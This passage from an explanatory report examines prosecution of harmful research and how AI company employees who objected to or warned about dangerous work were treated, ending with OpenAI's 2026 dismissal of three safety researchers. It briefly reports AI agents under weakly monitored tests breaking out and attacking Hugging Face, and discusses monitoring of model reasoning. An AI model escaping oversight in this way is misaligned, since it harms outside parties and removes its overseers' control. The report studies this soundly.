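China has since made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. China's civil code now also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect human health, ethics and the public interest.

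No scientist other than He Jiankui is confirmed to have created a gene-edited baby, so his prison sentence may have deterred others. However, most scientists already opposed such experiments in 2018, and the condemnation that followed his announcement may have discouraged imitators more than the sentence did.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil-protection official, met to assess the danger. In a television interview around the time of the meeting, De Bernardinis said the tremors were favorable because they released energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

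Prosecutors argued that the seven's careless assessment and false reassurance had persuaded some residents to stay indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. They did not accuse the seven of failing to predict the earthquake. In 2012, a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014, an appeals court acquitted the scientists but upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis, who had made the reassuring statements on his own, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed this outcome in 2015. The head of the civil-protection agency, who had arranged the meeting to calm the public, was acquitted in a separate trial.

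After the first verdict, the head of Italy's commission on major risks resigned along with several colleagues, saying they could not work under such conditions. Three months later, seismologists warned of possible further shocks in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, and thousands of people spent the night outside their homes. No large earthquake came that night. Critics blamed fear of prosecution for the warning, but a cautious official might have issued it anyway.

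An AI company's safety team could react similarly. If prosecutors charged evaluators who had called a model safe, the remaining evaluators might warn about every model or stop giving opinions. Either response would make their warnings less useful to someone like Lena.

### What made these cases possible to prosecute

These are famous cases and not a representative sample, but the differences between them suggest what a prosecutor needs.

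| Case | Was there a clear rule? | Who made the decision? | What harm had occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, a ban on software that defeats emissions tests | Code and emails linked it to particular people | Extra pollution and deceived buyers |
| UCLA | Yes, on training and protective clothing | Harran ran the laboratory | One death |
| He Jiankui | Yes on licensing, but no specific crime of embryo editing | He announced it himself | Three births, with no proven injury |
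| L'Aquila | No rule on how to describe the risk | Seven people at a meeting, but one gave the interview | 309 deaths |

The L'Aquila case involved by far the most deaths, yet six of the seven convictions were overturned. The other cases involved more definite rules. Lena's run breaks no clear rule, so a prosecutor would have to argue about how much isolation is enough. A researcher who fakes a safety test for a regulator would be much easier to prosecute, because the prosecutor could show that the reported result differs from the real one. Lawmakers could make cases like Lena's more clear-cut by forbidding long agent runs until the isolation setup has passed a specified test. But the test would need frequent updates, and a company could pass an outdated one and still run a dangerous experiment.

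Hundreds of people may contribute to a training run, but companies usually log who started it, which makes Lena easier to identify than the executive who set the deadline. The British approach avoids this by naming the responsible manager in advance, but it works only if that manager has the power to stop the run.

Even when ordinary disasters caused harm, courts took years to act. If Lena faced a certain $10 million penalty 11 years after the run, and valued future losses 10% less for each year of delay, it would deter her about as much as a $3.1 million penalty today. After the worst kinds of AI accident, there might be no functioning court to impose the penalty. He Jiankui's case suggests a better approach, because the court did not have to wait for a child to become ill. A law could likewise punish a manager for starting a run without the required test, even if the run went well.

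### Junior staff and their bosses

Prosecutors often begin with junior staff because those employees wrote the emails and did the work. Samuel Buell, a former prosecutor, finds that jurors can then see the defendants as scapegoats for their managers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with the aviation regulator over pilot training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Duke Law Professor Samuel Buell on the Limits of Individual Prosecutions*, Buell still defends starting with junior staff.

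A working paper by Donelson, Hopkins and Tillet suggests that executives do not escape punishment altogether. According to UVA Darden, it covers more than 7,000 alleged white-collar crimes and finds that prosecutors were 23% less likely to charge executives than other suspects. Charged executives were 12% more likely to go to jail, and their sentences were almost eight months longer. The lower charging rate and the harsher punishment roughly cancel out. The study includes only people investigators had already identified, so it would miss executives who left no evidence.

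There are good reasons to keep some liability for junior staff. An engineer who could go to prison has a reason to refuse an illegal order and, if she has already obeyed it, a reason to testify against whoever gave it. US prosecutors had charged eight people by August 2017, and Liang was the first to be sentenced, according to Gardner Web's *Convicted VW Diesel Engineer Gets 40 Months in U.S. Prison*. His plea agreement required him to cooperate, and DW reports that he gave the Justice Department important information.

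But Liang began to cooperate only after regulators had uncovered the fraud, so his fear of prison helped prosecutors but didn't prevent any pollution. He also received a harsher sentence than prosecutors requested, which might make the next engineer less willing to confess.

A promise of immunity from prosecution made in advance would be more reliable. The Justice Department already offers this to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who reports it and meets certain conditions. A similar rule for AI crimes could protect an employee who reports an illegal run before it causes harm, while the manager who ordered it would still be liable. The employee would have a reason to report quickly, before a colleague did. The rule would not help Lena unless lawmakers first made her run illegal.

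## What AI employees report, and what happened to those who refused or spoke out

Workers at AI companies have a shorter record of objecting to dangerous work than engineers, doctors or bankers, but it includes refusals, internal warnings, resignations and disputed dismissals. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to speak, so it shows what can happen to an objector more reliably than how often it happens.

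### How many employees are worried

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But many of these researchers worked at universities, and only about 15% of those invited took part. The questions were also about the future of AI, so the answers don't show whether AI company employees fear retaliation or know where to report a danger.

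A petition gives a better estimate of how many company staff are worried. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she had signed it with 1,385 others. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies.

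The number of people who signed the petition is only a minimum for how many were worried. If 10% of staff signed, the share who were worried could be 10%, or it could be 50% with four out of five of them keeping quiet. Signing also didn't involve refusing any work. The signers jointly asked the government to act, and they could continue working on the same training runs.

There is less evidence about employees' fear of speaking out. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired together with Wang in October 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups (Hindustan Times). He may overstate the fear, because colleagues who felt safe had less reason to contact him, or understate it, because the most frightened may have avoided contacting someone the company had just fired.

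The companies could find out more by surveying their own staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists, among the signs of a healthy risk culture, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so. An employee who distrusts her employer may not believe that a survey is anonymous, but researchers can get around this by asking each person to flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. Suppose 65 of 100 employees say "yes" when asked whether they would fear for their jobs after reporting a danger. About 50 of those answers came from the coin, so about 15 of the other 50 employees, or 30%, are afraid.

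### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The company promises not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline and acknowledges employees' right to go to the government. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

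xAI stated in its August 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Devin Kim had raised safety proposals inside the company, and his lawsuit against xAI alleges that it fired him over them in September 2025. As publicly traded companies, Alphabet and Meta must give staff a confidential way to report accounting problems, but that is not much use to someone worried about an AI agent.

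None of these promises would settle whether Lena may discuss her run with an outside safety researcher. Anthropic partly answered this question in October 2026, when it announced that staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would get "employee-like access" to its systems. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs. That gives researchers a rule they can follow. The employees OpenAI dismissed that month asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

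### Engineers who declined the work

The clearest refusal at an AI company came from nine engineers in Google's cloud division in early 2018. They declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from other networks, because they did not want to help the government wage war. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that a senior executive had postponed the feature in response, while another source said the group had reduced its scope. None of the nine appears to have lost a job over the refusal.

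Unlike Lena, they acted together, had their colleagues' respect, and were hard for Google to replace. But their refusal only delayed Google, which later developed an air-gapped cloud and announced in 2024 that the US government had authorized it for secret and top-secret work.

Google staff also objected that year to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let its contract expire in 2019, but the project continued and Palantir reportedly took over the work. Whether the protest succeeded therefore depends on whether the employees cared more about not taking part or about preventing the harm.

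Not everyone in the industry shared those objections. When Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 US AI professionals about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% felt positive and 24% felt negative. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a company that loses nine engineers over military work can often find others willing to do it.

More people lost their jobs over later protests. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. Google kept the contract. Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 over protests about its work for Israel's military. That September, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off the unit's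 access to some services. Microsoft's president credited the newspaper's reporting.

None of the public accounts of the 2025 and 2026 safety disputes described below involves an employee declining a particular task. The employees objected, resigned or lost their jobs after other disagreements. Some employees may still have refused quietly, by asking for a different project, working slowly or finding other work to do, none of which would make the news. After the October 2026 dismissals, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin half-jokingly urged staff at AI companies to "pace" by taking a long lunch and calling their mothers (thezvi). If many researchers did that, their managers might notice the delay without receiving a refusal.

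The industry's most effective collective threat was a response to OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and he was back within days. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, so they risked little by signing. They also protected their money, because a pending sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving. Lena's colleagues would put their money at risk if they threatened to walk out over a training run. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees appear not to have signed.

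### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In the few months to May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety left OpenAI, by Transformer's count. Their reasons varied, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. His resignation publicized the problem, but OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its work to other groups.

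Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Under the exit agreement, he had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing his vested shares, which were worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused to sign. To keep the right to speak, he was willing to risk more than three times the $600,000 that the most troubled of the twelve researchers in the earlier example would give up to stay out of the run.

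Vox reported on the exit agreements on 17 May. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the clauses, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. A lawsuit would have taken far longer, and he might have lost.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public after other channels fail. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names.

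In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. They said employees had to waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. No SEC penalty over the agreements appears to be public. Before the complaint became known, OpenAI had already made the concession that mattered most to former employees, in response to newspaper coverage.

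### Warnings inside the company

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. In March 2024, three months after he first raised the problem internally, he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission. CNBC covered his letters, and within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had identified.

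Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a congressional letter described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. According to the lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

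This is very close to Lena's situation. The employees used the option with the least personal risk and identified the right weakness, but the tests went ahead and the agents broke out. In late October, OpenAI said its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company designed those monitors with hindsight, so better monitoring beforehand might not have worked as well. But even a few hours' notice could have let someone stop the agents.

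OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

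In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company gave sexual discrimination against a male employee as the reason, which she denies. A court could try to establish whether the discrimination happened, but that would not settle why she was dismissed. Her objections might have contributed to the decision even if the accusation was true, and the company might have honestly believed a false accusation.

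Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had a similar dispute with the company in 2021. She had publicly criticized it over the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google said it dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential documents out of its systems. Companies have good reason to punish real leaks, but they can also use information rules as an excuse to dismiss someone. Safety researchers handle secrets and talk to outsiders as part of their work, so an employer that looks closely can probably find that many of them have broken a rule.

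### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so he did not face dismissal. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and he left days later, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He later repeated the warning in testimony. A CBS News headline about the testimony, which appears on the page of *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), describes an "Anthropic whistleblower" doubling down.

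After Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed pacing AI development. The petition, the hack and METR's report also came before those endorsements, so it is impossible to say how much his resignation contributed. He probably helped by becoming publicly identified with a worry that many employees shared, and by giving up his unvested shares. But his departure is not known to have stopped any particular project.

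### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The three and the company agree on some of the events but not on the reason for the dismissals.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-written with Wang, arguing that companies should preserve their ability to monitor a model's written reasoning because it offers a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal against designs that would make this reasoning harder to read. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist. In August, he and others wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt,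 and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR ran that investigation with help from Greenblatt, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had helped organize the call for pacing and, according to KJZZ, coined the term.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called the three researchers in, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. California limits employers' access to workers' personal messages, except in investigations of misconduct.

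About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement on 9 October, its research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The research leaders added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and keeps individual employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.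 It has also described a "pattern of misconduct" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal for this purpose, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company or being the source of The Information's article. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information. The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message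 by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

In an open letter published on 8 October, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later said part of him hoped the dismissals were only the result of a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

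OpenAI has said little, which is consistent with either account. An employer with strong evidence may keep quiet to protect trade secrets, the former employees' privacy or its position in a future lawsuit, and an employer with weak evidence may keep quiet to hide that weakness. The researchers can speak more freely but may not know everything the investigators found.

#### What Congress did

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the first reports by saying that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models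 paused until independent oversight was in place. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, Constantin reports. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

The signers could not force OpenAI to answer because their party, the Democrats, was in the minority. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, which might establish what happened, but they cannot reinstate the researchers.

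#### What a court would have to decide

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by any of the three appears to be public. They may still sue, since employees in California generally have three years to do so under section 1102.5. If they signed arbitration agreements, they might also pursue a claim privately.

Their strongest argument would be about their internal warnings. As safety researchers, they are among the employees most likely to be covered by SB 53, and the act allows reports to senior executives. But they would have to show that they had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and a proposal about industry standards may be neither. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are harder to defend under either statute, because neither lists outside safety groups as recipients. Korbak could reply that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR, so those conversations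 needed no whistleblower protection.

OpenAI could still argue that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway over the information rules. The best evidence would be how it treated other employees who did the same things. Korbak says people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a basic security practice. If dozens of colleagues used them for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to cite them as a reason for dismissal. If it had dismissed others for similar conduct who had no record of safety advocacy, the researchers' case would be much weaker.

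#### What happened to the outside evaluators

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from its work with outside evaluators, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. The evaluators cannot see the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. The three researchers also consider the terms a retreat from the pledge.

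One condition is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from rumors and honest misunderstandings. But if Lena told an evaluator that her manager had rejected a month of tests, and no document recorded it, the public might never hear about it. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is happening.

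Before those agreements, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah pointed out in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that commits companies to using outside evaluators. All three help whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and they treat the timing as evidence that self-policing fails. The leak investigation had begun weeks earlier, so the timing alone cannot show that.

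### The cases compared

| Case | What the employee did | Employer's stated reason or response | Law that might apply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Google engineers, 2018 | Refused to build a security feature | Postponed the feature | Federal protection for joint action, though doubtful for an ethical aim | Kept their jobs; Google built such a product later |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Criticized the company's treatment of a colleague | Moving confidential documents | Federal protection for joint action, unless she counted as a manager | Dismissed |
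| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Reported internally, then to a regulator and the public | Referred him to OpenAI | State whistleblower law, if he suspected a violation | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Took security concerns to the board | Leaking information | Section 1102.5, if he suspected a violation | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned and refused to promise silence | Apologized for the exit terms | SEC rule against impeding reports | Kept his shares; OpenAI dropped the terms |
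| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | Proposed safety measures | No immediate comment | Section 1102.5 and a public-policy claim | Says xAI fired him; sued in June 2026 |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Objected to a product launch | Sexual discrimination, which she denies | Section 1102.5, if she suspected a violation | Dismissed |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Warned executives about weak monitoring | Tests had to move fast | SB 53, if they were covered and the danger was catastrophic | Tests continued; agents attacked Hugging Face |
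| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Resigned and warned the public | None, as he left voluntarily | None that protects a purely public warning | Lost unvested shares; reached a huge audience |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Raised concerns internally and worked with outside researchers | Mishandling sensitive information | SB 53 or section 1102.5 for internal reports | Dismissed; no public lawsuit |

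Only Kim is publicly known to have sued his employer over his dismissal, and there has been no verdict in his case. No court ruling or official penalty caused any of the changes in the last column.

### What publicity achieved

Publicity did more. It restored Kokotajlo's equity in about a week, led Microsoft to block harmful prompts and preceded the executives' endorsement of pacing. Wiblin offers a plausible explanation in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and executives worry that staff will leave, or that talented people will refuse to join, if they see the company as the villain. When Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill became public, he writes, critics objected that it would stop states from halting dangerous AI training. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft but, by his account, had not agreed to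 let states halt training.

This kind of pressure depends on how much companies need their researchers, so it could fade if AI systems take over more of the research. It also works best on a problem that outsiders can understand in a sentence, such as "sign this or lose your shares", rather than a technical one such as "the isolation setup may be too weak for a more opaque agent". Publicity tends to change a policy after the event. None of these cases shows it stopping a training run due to start in three days.

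Public attention has not restored anyone's job either. The three OpenAI researchers received national coverage, support from former colleagues and a letter from 20 members of Congress, but OpenAI stood by its decision.

### The cases nobody hears about

Journalists learn about dismissals more easily than about ordinary disagreements. Suppose 200 employees each object to a project in a year. Their companies change the project in 120 cases, overrule 70 employees without punishing them, and dismiss ten. If only the dismissals reach the news, every objector in the news lost a job, although 95% of objectors kept theirs. An employee who relies on the news would then overestimate the danger of objecting, and might stay silent when her company would have listened.

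The public record could also understate retaliation, because some employees settle and agree to keep the terms secret, and others lose in private arbitration. An employee on a visa may leave the country without telling anyone why. No count includes people who never object because they have read about the ten dismissals, although their silence may be the largest effect of retaliation. The record also omits quiet refusals, including any that persuaded a manager to drop a dangerous project.

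Researchers would need a list of objections as well as a list of dismissals to measure the risk of refusing or reporting. A company could supply the list of objections from its own reporting channel, with names removed. Casar and his colleagues sought part of this information when they asked Altman in their letter whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups.
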